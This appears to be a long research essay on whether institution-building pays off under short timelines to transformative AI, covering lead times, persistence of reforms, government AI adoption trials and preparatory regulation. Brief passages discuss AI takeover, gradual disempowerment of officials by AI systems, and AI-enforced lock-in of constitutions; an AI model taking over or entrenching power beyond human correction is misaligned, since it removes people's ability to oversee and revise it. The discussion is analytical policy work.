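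Staff numbers are an imperfect measure of capacity. Some of the jobs may have been unnecessary, and supporters of the cuts expected better software to replace some of the people. But a tax agency that loses a quarter of its staff in five months also loses experienced auditors, and new hires take a long time to become as good. Watney warns that the next administration can gut what the last one built, so anyone who wants to build new capacity should account for that risk.

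### Why protection can be quicker than construction

A working institution needs money, staff, legal powers and public trust, and it can fail quickly because losing any one of them can stop it. Building an institution means assembling all of these, usually in sequence, starting with the law and followed by the budget, the recruits and the experience. Defenders of an existing institution already have these in place and need to stop a particular threat. In most democracies, a reform needs the agreement of several bodies, but a single court or chamber can often block a change.

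In March 2025, a federal judge ordered six American departments to reinstate thousands of recently hired employees, about a month after most of them had lost their jobs. Recruiting and training that many new officials would have taken longer than a month. But the Supreme Court suspended the order in April.

Poland illustrates how much harder it can be to repair institutions than to prevent the damage. The government that took office in December 2023 inherited judges whom its predecessor had appointed under disputed rules. Simply dismissing them would repeat what it accused its predecessor of doing, but leaving them in place lets the damage to the courts continue. Blocking the appointments would have avoided the problem.

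The model from the previous section allows a rough comparison between promoting a 20-year reform and defending an equally valuable institution that already works. Suppose a donor can fund either one and transformative AI arrives in year five. If the reform succeeds, it yields 0.625 units of ordinary benefit and a quarter of its transition value. With a 20% chance of success, the median of Founders Pledge's estimate, its expected value is 0.125 units plus 5% of the transition value. If the existing institution would otherwise collapse after one year and not recover, saving it preserves four years of ordinary benefit and all of its transition value. A campaign that lowers the chance of collapse by five percentage points is therefore worth 0.2 units plus 5% of the transition value. At equal cost, it is the better choice however large the transition value is.

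If AI arrives in year 15 instead, the reform will be three quarters built. The campaign must then lower the chance of collapse by between 8 and 15 percentage points, depending on the transition value. A short timeline thus favours defending institutions over building them, as long as the danger is real. Defending an institution that nobody was going to attack achieves nothing, and if a country would soon recover by itself, as Mauritius did, preventing the loss saves only a year or two of ordinary benefit. Defence may also have to succeed every year, because a single successful attack is enough to cause the loss.

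### Lead times by layer

"Institutional reform" covers work at several levels of the state. Lead times differ more between these levels than most estimates of when transformative AI will arrive differ from each other. The ranges below are rough judgements based on a handful of cases.

| Layer | Time to build | Time to lose | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unit of up to a few hundred people | 4 to 12 months | Days to months | DARPA and the Vaccine Taskforce; 18F, a US government software team that closed overnight in March 2025 |
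| An agency | 1 to 2 years to open, often 5 to 10 to work well | Months | NASA and Homeland Security; the US Agency for International Development |
| A civil service | 20 years or more | 1 to 5 years | US hiring by examination; the federal staff cuts |
| A legal culture | 20 to 40 years or more | 2 to 10 years | The World Bank's rule-of-law projections; Hungary and the United States |

Legal culture here means the habit, among officials and citizens, of treating the law as binding even when it is inconvenient. The civil service figure is consistent with both American history and the World Bank's projections. Hiring by examination began with a tenth of federal posts in 1883 and took 26 years to reach nearly two thirds.

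If transformative AI is five years away, nothing larger than a unit or a single agency can be built from scratch and working in time. The British and American AI institutes began as units of this kind. With ten years, an agency has time to make mistakes and correct them, and a civil service reform can be partly in place. Ten years is still too short to build a new legal culture, although an existing one may need defending.

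Institutions that can be built quickly also depend on ones that take longer. A new unit hires under the civil service's pay rules, and its orders have force only if courts uphold them and people obey the courts. Colombia had this problem between 2002 and 2008, when it enlarged its armed forces from about 300,000 to more than 400,000 and extended the state's presence into areas that rebels had held. The murder rate fell by almost half and kidnappings by 83%. Better policing also led to far more criminal cases, and the World Bank found that the courts, which the government had not reformed at the same pace, struggled to keep up. A government that sets up an AI inspectorate within a year could have similar trouble with the courts as soon as a company challenges one of its orders.

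## Whether institutions built now would outlast the transition

If transformative AI arrives five years into a 20-year court reform, the judges already trained will still be at work immediately afterward. The case against slow reform depends on the assumption that this hardly matters, because the effects of earlier work will "wash out" once AI has remade society. People who plan around AI timelines often rely on this assumption without stating it.

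Aldred (2022), in *Will Aldred's Quick takes*, calculated that a 0.5% yearly risk of nuclear conflict adds up to 22% over 50 years but only 7% over 15, and concluded that short timelines make everything except AI less important. He counted the risk only until transformative AI arrives. He acknowledged that this makes sense only if the world after that is a "different ball game", which he thought a fair assumption.

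Michael Aird, whose conversations with Aldred had inspired the calculation, replied under the name MichaelA. He thought the assumption was at least 50% likely to be roughly true, but less than 99% likely to be almost entirely true. He wanted the remaining doubt to affect which causes people choose.

Aird had first raised the problem in February 2021, in Cotra's *AMA* (2021), an online question session with Ajeya Cotra, who had written a report on AI timelines at Open Philanthropy. Suppose, he wrote, that transformative AI arrives in 2050 and the transition is over by 2060. Could work to improve institutional decision-making do any predictable good after 2060, apart from its effects on the years before? Aird suspected that some effective altruists assumed it could not, and he doubted that this follows from the definition of transformative AI. The definition requires a change as large as the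 industrial revolution, and many countries, religions and political systems outlived that one by decades or centuries. People who campaigned for democracy or the abolition of slavery before it happened also affected the world after it, probably in ways they could have predicted to be good. (A forecast would still have helped them, Aird added, because they could have concentrated on the countries about to become powerful.)

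Britain's campaigns against the slave trade and for a wider vote are a limited precedent for building institutions before transformative AI, because much of their work took place during the industrial revolution. The organised campaign against the slave trade began in 1787 and succeeded in 1807, when cotton mills were already spreading. Most working-class men could not vote until 1867 at the earliest. The industrial revolution lasted long enough for campaigners to finish this work, but a transition of a few years would not give them enough time.

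Cotra replied that she had not thought deeply about the question, but her first intuition was that the best reason to expect an influence to last more than several hundred years is "lock-in", meaning technology that passes on values far more reliably than anything available today. She suggested that many people may ignore effects after transformative AI because they expect such technology to follow soon afterwards. Aird mostly agreed, but thought that people were treating the "most compelling reason" as the "only reason" and a substantial chance as near-certainty. He would still have put more resources into lock-in around the time of the transition than into other ways of influencing what comes later.

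Several hundred years is also a much higher standard than most reforms have to meet. Someone who pays for better courts usually hopes for a few decades of benefit, and an effect that lasted 45 years beyond the arrival of transformative AI would be a success.

*How I'm thinking about the next 3 years*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes finding work with reliably good effects after the transition as "a really high bar", because nobody knows whether there will still be democracy or an economy.

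An institution could last in three ways. It could stay in force, as a constitution can. Whoever replaces it could copy it. Or AI could enforce its decisions for a very long time.

### Institutions that continue

The United States Constitution took effect in 1789, when most Americans farmed, and it is still in force. Such institutions last partly because people arrange their property, contracts and careers around them. In an emergency, officials also tend to use the rules they already have, because they have no time to write new ones. Both reasons would still apply in the early years of the transition.

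But the American case is unusual. National constitutions adopted since 1789 have lasted less than 20 years on average, even without disruption from AI. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores a future in which human-level AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome, so it is only weak evidence that institutions would not survive the transition.

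An institution can also keep its form while losing its function. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a government whose citizens still vote and whose officials still allocate budgets, but AI systems make the decisions that matter. Nobody seizes power in this scenario. Officials delegate to AI because each step makes sense on its own. As a result, they lose the capacity to deliberate and have to delegate more.

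The paper describes a possible mechanism but offers little evidence of how likely it is. The outcome does have a precedent in the Roman Senate, which kept meeting for some six centuries after Augustus took most of its power. The value of a reform to a court or parliament after the transition therefore depends more on whether its members still decide anything than on whether the institution survives.

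### Institutions that successors copy

An institution can disappear and still shape its replacement. In 1935 Britain's Parliament passed the Government of India Act, which gave the provinces elected governments and was meant to join them with the princely states in a federation. Too few princes agreed, so the federation never formed. British rule ended in 1947, but India's constitution of 1950 reused much of the act's text, including its division of powers between the centre and the provinces.

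The drafters wanted a document that officials already understood, and they had little time to invent a new one. Governments in the middle of an AI transition might be in the same position. Copying an institution also requires less than keeping it going, because the original only has to be well known and look useful when somebody needs a model.

However, copying an institution preserves its flaws as well as its strengths. The 1935 act let a British governor take over a province's government, and India's central government has since used a clause based on this power to take over states more than 100 times. An institution's form is also easier to copy than its function, as India's school programme and its clinics have shown. The result is hard to predict because the people in charge after the transition will choose what to copy.

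Some parts of a reform are probably easier to carry through the transition than others. If AI systems come to decide most ordinary lawsuits, the skills of judges trained today may be of little use. But a right of appeal, or a duty to give reasons for a decision, could apply to an AI judge almost unchanged.

### Institutions that AI enforces

The philosopher William MacAskill argues against the washing-out view in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He draws on *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which defines a feature of society as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. A locked-in feature may keep changing, as long as the range of likely outcomes has become much narrower.

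According to MacAskill, a government that dominated the world after AGI and wanted to preserve a constitution could train an AI to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it, and then give that AI authority over military and police robots. The government could store copies of the AI in several places so that no single accident destroyed them all, and periodically reload the original to check that later versions had kept the same goals. This would be like being able to ask Madison and Hamilton what they meant, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court. Two rival countries could make a treaty binding in a similar way if each could verify what the other's military AI was built to obey.

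MacAskill argues that a political order could last indefinitely, though none has so far, because the causes of past upheaval may end. Rulers die and their successors want different things, but an AI need not die, and its designers can choose its successors' goals. Inventions have often upset the existing order, but at some point there may be few important ones left to make. A dominant power would also have no foreign rivals to overthrow it.

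A regime would not need all this at the start. If it could secure itself for ten years, it could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill thinks the American founders may already have begun such a process. Their liberal values have lasted over 250 years and could last far longer if the United States develops superintelligence first and builds AI-enforced institutions based on those values.

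All of this depends on conditions that may never hold. Developers would have to align an AI with a complicated constitution far more reliably than anyone can today, and either one power would have to dominate or rivals would have to be able to inspect each other's systems. Competition could also return. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a reply to an earlier version of the argument, the economist Robin Hanson points out that even a power that ruled the Earth would face alien rivals in roughly a billion years. That is a fair objection to the word "forever", but it doesn't affect decisions about whether to fund a court reform.

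A more practical objection is that lock-in would preserve bad institutions as firmly as good ones. The US Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. An AI that enforced the founders' intentions might have kept slavery in place much longer.

MacAskill also argues that nobody should apply the washing-out view selectively. An AI that took over would probably build its own civilisation, so anyone who thinks we cannot predict which civilisations will turn out better has no long-term reason to prevent the takeover. Most people who worry about takeover do make that prediction, so they cannot reject every other judgement about the distant future as guesswork. But the effect of one civil service reform after a century is probably small and much harder to predict than the enormous difference between human and AI rule.

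If lock-in happens during the transition, good institutions matter because they influence what becomes permanent. That influence is already part of their value during the transition, so counting it again as a benefit of persistence would exaggerate the case for reform. Lock-in adds separate value only if it happens after the transition, a possibility Aird thought people were neglecting.

### How long effects have lasted in the past

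Economists have studied whether institutions still affect societies long after they end. From 1573 to 1812, Spain's forced labour system, the mita, required villages in parts of what are now Peru and Bolivia to send a seventh of their working-age men each year to the mines at Potosí and Huancavelica.

In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, Dell (2010) compared districts on either side of the mita's old boundary. If nothing else changes abruptly at the boundary, a sudden difference there is probably due to the mita. Households on the mita side now consume around 25% less, and the share of children with stunted growth is about six percentage points higher.

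The mita had ended nearly two centuries earlier, so Dell used Spanish and Peruvian records to trace how its influence survived. Mita districts had fewer large landowners and less education. Large estates elsewhere invested in roads, and mita districts still have about a third less road per square kilometer.

The study should encourage reformers, because it shows that an institution's effects can outlive it by many generations. It gives less support to the idea that people can predict those effects. Few people in 1812 would have guessed that a lack of powerful landowners would leave a district poorer. The mita also had 239 years to shape the region, while a reform that AI interrupts in its fifth year would have had very little time to do the same. And the rural Andes industrialised less than most places, so a legacy that lasted there is weak evidence about what would survive a complete transformation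 of the economy.

Many studies of this kind may also overstate their results. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other for many reasons, so a map of an old institution can match a map of modern incomes by coincidence. *The standard errors of persistence* (Kelly, 2019) tested 27 studies from leading journals by replacing the historical variable with "spatial noise", random values that are similar in nearby places. In most of the studies, the noise often fitted the modern data better than the real history did.

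In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly applied three checks for such geographical patterns to 25 studies. The effects typically shrank by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant. *The standard errors of persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2025) has since proposed a new statistical procedure to deal with the problem.

Dell's method compares places close to each other, so its results depend less on broad regional trends. But neighbouring districts share markets and weather, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated districts would. Researchers are also more likely to study institutions that left a visible mark than the many that left none. Long persistence is possible, but it is therefore probably less common than this literature implies.

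### What persistence adds to a half-built reform

Suppose, contrary to the value model above, that the finished part of a reform has some chance of yielding its ordinary benefit until year 50. If AI arrives in year five, a quarter of a 20-year reform will be finished. If that quarter is certain to survive, it will yield 0.25 units a year for 45 years, or 11.25 units in total. The reform would yield much more if people kept working on it through the transition until it was complete.

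The table shows how persistence would change the break-even transition values, using the same illustrative figures as before.

| Project, with AI in year 5 | No persistence | 20% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-year project, finished and survives | 45 | 36 | 22.5 |
| 20-year reform, survives but stays a quarter built | 157.5 | 148.5 | 135 |
| 20-year reform, work continues to the end | 157.5 | 126 | 78.75 |

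A 50% chance that a reform made now will outlast the transition is generous. Aird thought it at least 50% likely that the effects of reforms generally wash out, and even if they don't, a particular reform may still fail to survive.

Persistence helps finished projects most. At 50% persistence, the two-year project needs half as much transition value as before, while the reform that stays a quarter built needs only a seventh less. This slower reform benefits in the same proportion only if somebody keeps building it. A threshold reform gains nothing unless work continues or somebody copies the design, as happened with India's unbuilt federation.

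Lock-in would outweigh all these figures. A 2% chance that a quarter-built reform lasts 10,000 years would add 50 units, more than the finished reform is worth without AI. But an equal chance of locking in something as harmful as the reform is beneficial, for the same length of time, would cancel the gain. Lock-in therefore favours reforms whose long-run effects are very likely to be good. Fair elections and workable procedures for amending laws are better candidates than most, because they let later generations correct earlier mistakes.

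## Whether AI can supply the government capacity that is missing

The case against slow reform also assumes that AI could later do the same work more cheaply, and that much of the money spent on human capacity now would therefore be wasted. The UK government's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks* presents AI assistants as part of a drive to save £45 billion. Computer Weekly cites an estimate from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, that AI could support up to 41% of public sector tasks.

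The rival claim is that AI and capable government are complements, each making the other more useful. A model can draft a decision on someone's benefits, but officials must first buy the model and connect it to the right records. Someone must also have the legal authority to act on the draft and know enough to notice when it is wrong. In Chile, AI-assisted reports on procurement officers' performance improved efficiency only when the officers' managers could see them too, according to J-PAL's *AI for social good*.

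The substitution argument is a stronger case for waiting to save money than for waiting to save time. Suppose that in year five AI becomes good enough to double the pace of a 20-year reform. A government that waits for it finishes after 15 years. A government that starts now has done a quarter of the work by year five, does the rest at double speed and finishes after 12.5 years. Even if AI made all the early work useless, the government that started now would finish no later than the one that waited, unless the early work got in the way, as a long contract for soon-outdated software might.

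### Why rules get stricter on the way down

Pahlka (2024), a former US deputy chief technology officer, argues that laws usually leave officials room for judgement, but that this room shrinks at each level of the hierarchy until the people doing the work have almost none. She calls this the "cascade of rigidity".

The federal law on information security, for example, lists about 300 safeguards, and software teams are supposed to choose the ones that suit their project. But managers at several levels must approve each launch, and few of them can tell which safeguards matter. Compliance officers risk blame for a missing safeguard but very little for a delay. In practice, teams have to implement all 300. This can add months or years to a project and leaves less time for testing, which does more for security.

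Hiring works much the same way. In 2017 a young researcher called Jack Cable beat 600 others in a Pentagon contest to find security flaws, then applied for a job there. A personnel officer could not match the programming tools on Cable's résumé to the job description and rejected the application. When the technical team objected, the personnel office advised Cable to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years and try again. Cable got the job only after senior officials intervened.

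Pahlka expected the Biden administration's rules on government AI to become more rigid too. One official had already told health researchers that they could not use "algorithms", which would have ruled out basic statistics. The rules also called for public consultation. The standard federal procedure for that takes four years on average, and by then the AI system would be long out of date.

An agency may also understand its own work too poorly to know where AI would help. Pahlka worked with California's unemployment agency in the summer of 2020 and found that none of its 5,000 staff understood how its computer systems worked together. The agency had spent 11 years trying to buy a replacement. Pahlka concludes that using AI well will depend more on competent staff than on how strict the rules are. The evidence comes from individual cases, mostly ones where something went wrong, so it shows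 how the problem arises better than it shows how common the problem is.

AI could relieve some of the administrative burden by filling in the paperwork for 300 safeguards, or by turning a list of specifications into a tender that meets every legal requirement. But if a manager is too cautious to approve a plan with 60 safeguards, automating the paperwork only makes it easier to keep requiring 300.

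Caputo (2026) is more hopeful in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. Expert agencies are hard for courts, legislators and the public to understand, and American law has responded by requiring agencies to keep ever more records, give more reasons and consult more. The government recently spent three years changing one number in its air quality standard for fine particles, processing 700,000 comments and writing a 200-page preamble along the way. AI could help officials get through the comments and help a judge or a congressional committee find the assumptions the decision depends on.

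Caputo argues that the law must also change for this to work. Agencies would have to document how they test and update each AI system, and some updates would count as changes to the rule the system applies. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their AI properly. On this view, AI can make accountability less burdensome, but only after legislators and judges do the slow work of changing the law.

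### Vaintrob's adoption gap

In *The AI Adoption Gap*, a report for Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) applies the idea of complements to the timing of transformative AI. The report begins with signs that the US government is behind the private sector in adopting AI. Private job listings were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and the Department of Defense held 70–90% of federal AI contracts, so civilian agencies were even further behind. Most of the causes predate AI: too few technical staff, complicated purchasing rules, outdated computer systems, and little reward for officials who try something new. AI also needs well-organised data, and much of the government's data is sensitive, scattered or still on paper.

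Vaintrob expects the gap in AI adoption between government and companies to widen. The causes of slow government adoption will persist, while competition forces companies to adapt. Companies that use AI well also gain money and experience that help them use the next system. If AI progress accelerates, a government that stays two years behind will fall further behind in capability each year. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, may be especially hard to fit into government rules. The gap might not widen if AI progress stalled, if adoption became a national priority, or if the government took direct control of AI development.

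A government that falls far enough behind may not understand what AI companies are doing, let alone check it. Power may also shift within the government to whichever department or faction uses AI best.

Slow adoption now also makes rushed adoption more likely later. After a serious cyberattack or an embarrassing failure, a president might order agencies to automate quickly, leaving them less time to test systems or train staff. By then a few companies may dominate the market, which would weaken the government's position as a customer. The systems would also be more capable, and so more dangerous to deploy untested, and the world might be less stable.

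Vaintrob favours measures that make government adoption of AI both faster and safer, such as hiring technical staff, organising data and speeding up the purchase of products that the government has already vetted. Vaintrob does not recommend faster adoption across the board, because insiders could tamper with government AI, automated military systems could escalate a conflict, and rival states could respond by automating recklessly.

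It also plans for two ways adoption could go wrong. If state capacity collapses and the federal government can no longer respond to AI, other bodies would have to do some of its work. Vaintrob suggests independent auditors, AI governance institutions in countries such as Britain or the Netherlands, and direct work with AI companies on their internal safety rules. To prepare for rushed adoption, outsiders could assemble teams of experts whom agencies can borrow at short notice, and develop tested tools and simple safeguards that still work in an emergency. Both plans have short lead times, and neither depends on general government reform succeeding first.

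### Objections to faster adoption

Critics of the report argued that officials who depend on AI will be reluctant to restrict it. The government already relies so heavily on Microsoft Office that it would struggle to ban the software even if it proved dangerous. The report's author shared the worry but thought that companies would have even more influence over a government that had no experts of its own or relied on a single supplier.

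A dispute in 2026 suggests that a government can depend on an AI company and still act against it. The Pentagon, which had reportedly used Anthropic's Claude in a military operation, declared the company a "supply chain risk", the first time it had done this to an American firm. But the dispute was largely about how the military could use AI, so it is weak evidence that a dependent government would restrict AI to protect the public.

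A second worry is that government contracts give AI companies more revenue, which speeds up AI development and leaves less time to prepare. As the author replied, the effect is probably small because private customers and investors spend far more than governments do.

The critics also pointed out that governments often act against their own people, so making a government more effective is not always an improvement. The author agreed but thought a government too weak to govern AI at all would be worse. That may be right for inspecting AI companies, but it is less convincing for police databases. An agency's general AI skills can serve either purpose, so whether a more effective government is an improvement depends on which agencies adopt AI and who can check them.

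The most important objection for AI timelines is that governments lack the will to regulate AI, not the competence. One critic argued that SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI safety, was competently written, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The author replied that governments need both will and competence, and nobody can be sure how willing they will be later. Another participant thought competence affects will, because people who expect the government to bungle regulation oppose it. That is plausible, but as the critic replied, making the whole government more competent and then waiting for the public to notice would take a very long time. A short timeline therefore favours building competence in the few agencies that would have to act.

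Critics also asked for evidence that gradual adoption is safer, but the report offers only reasoning. Two well-known failures suggest that avoiding a rushed start is not enough, since neither country introduced its system in an emergency. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used a crude automated calculation to demand money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients who did not owe it. The Dutch tax authority, which used an algorithm to select cases for checking, wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. More time helps only if an agency uses it to test the system and listens when people complain.

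### Federal adoption since the report

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that the number of AI uses listed by federal agencies grew from 710 in 2023 to more than 3,600, across 41 agencies, in 2025. Some of the increase reflects clearer reporting instructions, and the lists leave out the Department of Defense. They also count projects of very different sizes, so the totals cannot be used to judge whether the government is catching up with the private sector. Nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were still pilots or not yet in operation.

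Large agencies accounted for 76% of the total, up from 69% a year earlier. The 11 smallest agencies had 60 uses between them. Among systems for which agencies said who the builder was, contractors had worked on 72% of those in full operation and about half of those still in preparation. This could mean that newer projects rely more on government staff, or that agencies can build a prototype themselves but need a contractor to make it work at scale.

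Staffing has moved in the opposite direction. Federal job listings that asked for AI skills rose from 184 in 2021 to 318 in 2024, after the Biden administration began a hiring drive. From the start of 2025 to the spring of 2026, the government posted only 160 for full-time roles. Many of its recent hires were still on probation during the cuts of 2025, which made them easier to dismiss, though nobody knows how many left. Caputo notes that the government is losing human experts just as it adopts a technology that could do some of their thinking. The timing may be good if the substitution argument is correct, but agencies still need people who understand their AI systems to document how they are managing the risks. Brookings also found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems in operation lacked some of the required information about risk management.

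The other bottlenecks resemble those in Vaintrob's report. Agencies start planning their budgets a year and a half before the money becomes available, so they have to guess what AI will be able to do by then. Under a law meant to reduce the public's paperwork, getting approval to survey an agency's users can take six to nine months. Security reviews are designed for software that rarely changes, but AI companies update their models frequently.

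Many officials already use generative AI. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy et al., 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries. In the seven EU countries, 65% used generative AI at work, but only 19% said that their organisation had adopted AI. Across the whole sample, 79% of users said it made them more productive. The respondents came from an online panel and were probably keener on technology than their colleagues. Still, the lag that Vaintrob describes seems to lie mainly with organisations, since officials can quickly start using a chatbot but cannot rewrite their department's procedures around it.

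Earlier technology also gives reason for caution. British public services spent two decades going digital, and their productivity grew by only 0.2% a year between 1997 and 2019.

### What trials in government have found

*An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026) covers a six-month trial that gave 3,549 British office staff an AI assistant built into their email and documents. The evaluators surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 colleagues without the tool, and adjusted for differences between the two groups in job, background and enthusiasm for AI. They estimated that users saved 19 minutes a day, or about 4% of a standard working day. An earlier trial across the British government had put the figure at 26 minutes, but it had no comparison group. Neither trial assigned the tool at random, and both relied on people's own reports of their time.

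Time saved by staff may not lead to better government. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) followed 1,000 staff who had Copilot for three months and asked them to record each use in a diary for a week, which about a third did. It counted time as lost when staff discarded Copilot's output or did a task only because they had the tool. It found small savings on most tasks but no evidence that the department had become more productive, and the six colleagues interviewed who didn't have the tool had noticed no difference. With so few of these interviews and no measure of the department's output, the pilot could easily have missed a modest improvement.

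Randomised experiments give firmer results, but on narrower tasks. *Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 143 staff at the Central Bank of Ireland, some of whom were given a tool based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. On questions about long insurance documents, staff with the tool scored 17% higher and finished 34% sooner. On a data analysis task, they scored 12% lower and saved no time. Current models are far better at data analysis, so the second result may no longer hold.

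*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that will not go out of date so quickly. The researchers gave 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food assistance to 125 caseworkers who help people in Los Angeles apply for public benefits. Some caseworkers also saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot, and the researchers set its accuracy in advance, at levels from 53% to 100%.

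Caseworkers answered 49% of questions correctly without a chatbot's suggestions, and 76% with suggestions that were right at least 96% of the time. Once the chatbot was about 80% accurate, further improvements in its accuracy helped them less and less, because they often rejected correct advice. On the hardest questions, they scored only 65% even when every suggestion was correct. They also accepted bad advice, and a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy on easy questions by two thirds.

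These results support the substitution argument more than they may seem to. The real chatbot that inspired the study got 85% of the questions right by itself, more than the caseworkers did with nearly perfect help. On this test, a government would get more correct answers by using the chatbot alone. But it would first have to know how accurate the chatbot was. Gosciak and colleagues knew because two experts had independently checked the answer to every question. Caseworkers also do things the test did not measure, such as persuading people to apply.

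A good tool can also go unused. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that caseworkers in a 14-week Los Angeles pilot of the same chatbot tended to use it less over time, and that successful adoption needed continuing support from their organisations.

Some government work depends on judgement that is hard to write down. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, found that language models could follow the themes of a case over time but could not reliably pick out the notes that mattered for a family's goals, especially in complicated cases. Newer models may do better, but the agency would still need experienced social workers to judge whether they do.

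### AI tools for public decisions

Most of these trials used AI to speed up work that officials already do. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (Qureshi, 2025), an article for 80,000 Hours, describes tools that could improve the decisions themselves. Some, such as fact-checkers and forecasting systems, would help people work out what is true or likely. Others would help groups cooperate. An AI negotiator could search thousands of possible deals for one that both sides prefer, and a monitoring system could check that each side keeps to an agreement without revealing either side's other secrets. If AI compresses a century of change into a decade, governments will have only months to make decisions that used to take years, and such tools might help them keep up.

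Qureshi partly accepts the objection that companies will build these tools anyway, but argues that getting them even a few months earlier could matter, since a tool for verifying safety agreements is of little use if it arrives after the dangerous systems. It can take years to turn a working technology into a product. The technology behind mRNA vaccines worked by the mid-2000s, yet the first Covid vaccines based on it came only in late 2020. Companies also have little reason to build some of the tools because, while banks will pay for forecasts of share prices, few customers will pay for forecasts of how a new law might fail.

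General-purpose models have improved so much since the article appeared that the objection is now stronger for forecasting. It is weaker for adoption, because a company can sell a ministry an excellent forecast but cannot make the minister read it before a decision, and nobody will improve how ministers use forecasts by default.

The article also considers the objection that work on these tools could hasten dangerous AI. The effect is tiny compared with that of the billions companies already spend, and a fact-checker carries less risk than a system for strategic planning. Another objection is that people could misuse the tools, for instance to gain an unfair advantage in negotiations or to seize power. Qureshi thinks that truly malicious actors are rare and that most bad decisions come from misunderstanding. This is somewhat reassuring about everyday misuse but not about power grabs, because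 one malicious actor could be enough. The article's better answer is to give many institutions access, so that no single group gets far ahead. Because so much is uncertain, it suggests that only a few hundred more people should work on such tools for now.

### What AI replaces and what it makes scarcer

AI can already do much of the drafting, summarising and searching that takes up an official's day. Coding assistants also saved more than 1,000 technical staff in British government almost an hour a day, according to the UK government's *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year*. The substitution argument holds for this kind of work, so a plan to hire hundreds more people to do it over the next decade would probably waste money.

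An agency that uses AI to produce ten times as many reports needs more people who can spot the bad ones. Officials have usually learned to do this by spending years on routine work, so an agency that automates all of its junior jobs may later run out of senior officials who can judge its reports.

AI will also increase the demands on government from outside. Companies can use it to challenge more decisions in court, and lobbyists can use it to send more and better-argued comments on every proposed rule. A government that uses AI to save each official 19 minutes a day could still fall behind. Courts would fall behind first, because AI can help judges read the papers, but only judges have the authority to decide cases.

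Good records and knowledgeable buyers also become more valuable. No model can reconstruct a case file that nobody kept, and an agency that does not understand its own systems has to rely on its supplier to tell it what it needs.

AI may eventually become better than people at checking other AI systems, which would ease the shortage of judgement. It would not ease the shortage of legal authority, because authority depends on whom the public has agreed to obey and can remove, not on who is most capable. In a fast takeoff, a ministry would have to rely on the records, contracts and experienced staff it already had. A justice ministry that expects capable AI soon should therefore hire fewer clerks but start putting its case files in order now.

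## The argument that preparation makes institutions more valuable

An agency that inspects AI models needs engineers, secure computers and the legal right to see what companies have built. If assembling all this takes three years, and the danger becomes obvious only a year before transformative AI arrives, a government that waits for obvious danger will start too late. The case for preparation and the case against slow reform therefore both start from the fact that institutions take a long time to build.

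The two arguments apply to different institutions. Suppose AI arrives in five years and gives one year's warning. A small unit that takes eight months to set up can wait for the warning. A 20-year civil service reform will be unfinished even if it starts today. Anything that takes between one and five years will be ready only if the government starts before it is sure of the need.

### Winter and Bullock's four premises

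Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now while quickly building the ability to regulate it well later. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation. Their argument has four premises:

1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what good or harm it will bring, or how society should respond.
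3. Governments will have to oversee a technology this powerful, because it will have military as well as civilian uses.
4. The capacity to oversee it takes years to build, so governments cannot wait until it exists.

They do not defend the first premise, but it is easy to satisfy. Toby Ord's broad forecast, with about a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, is enough. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) extends the window to about 15 years.

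Winter and Bullock support the second premise by pointing out how quickly rules about AI go out of date. SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, having apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model. (That figure leaves out earlier research and failed attempts, so the contrast is less stark than it looks.) Winter and Bullock conclude that legislators should let an agency define which models a law covers, since an agency can update its definition without a new bill.

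The argument for the third premise compares AI with nuclear technology. Someone can believe that governments overregulated nuclear power and still not want private citizens to buy nuclear weapons. The comparison supports some oversight of transformative AI but does not show how much is needed.

The fourth premise matters most for the timing of institutional work, and it has the least support. Winter and Bullock say that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and designing flexible legal powers all take time, but they do not estimate how long. Past cases suggest that the premise is true of most agencies but not of small units that can borrow staff and authority from older bodies.

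Most of the measures they propose are modest. AI companies would have to report safety information to the government, and the law would protect employees who warned officials about serious risks. A "reserve corps" of private-sector experts would be on call to advise in an emergency. They estimate that an abandoned US reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

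Winter and Bullock also recommended against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Congress considered in 2025 and the Senate removed from a larger bill by 99 votes to 1. They opposed the ban because Congress passes few laws (only 27 in 2023) and would have found it hard to reverse a mistake. Blocking a measure like this doesn't require building anything, so it preserves a choice for later even if transformative AI is only a year away.

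### What it is worth to keep a choice open

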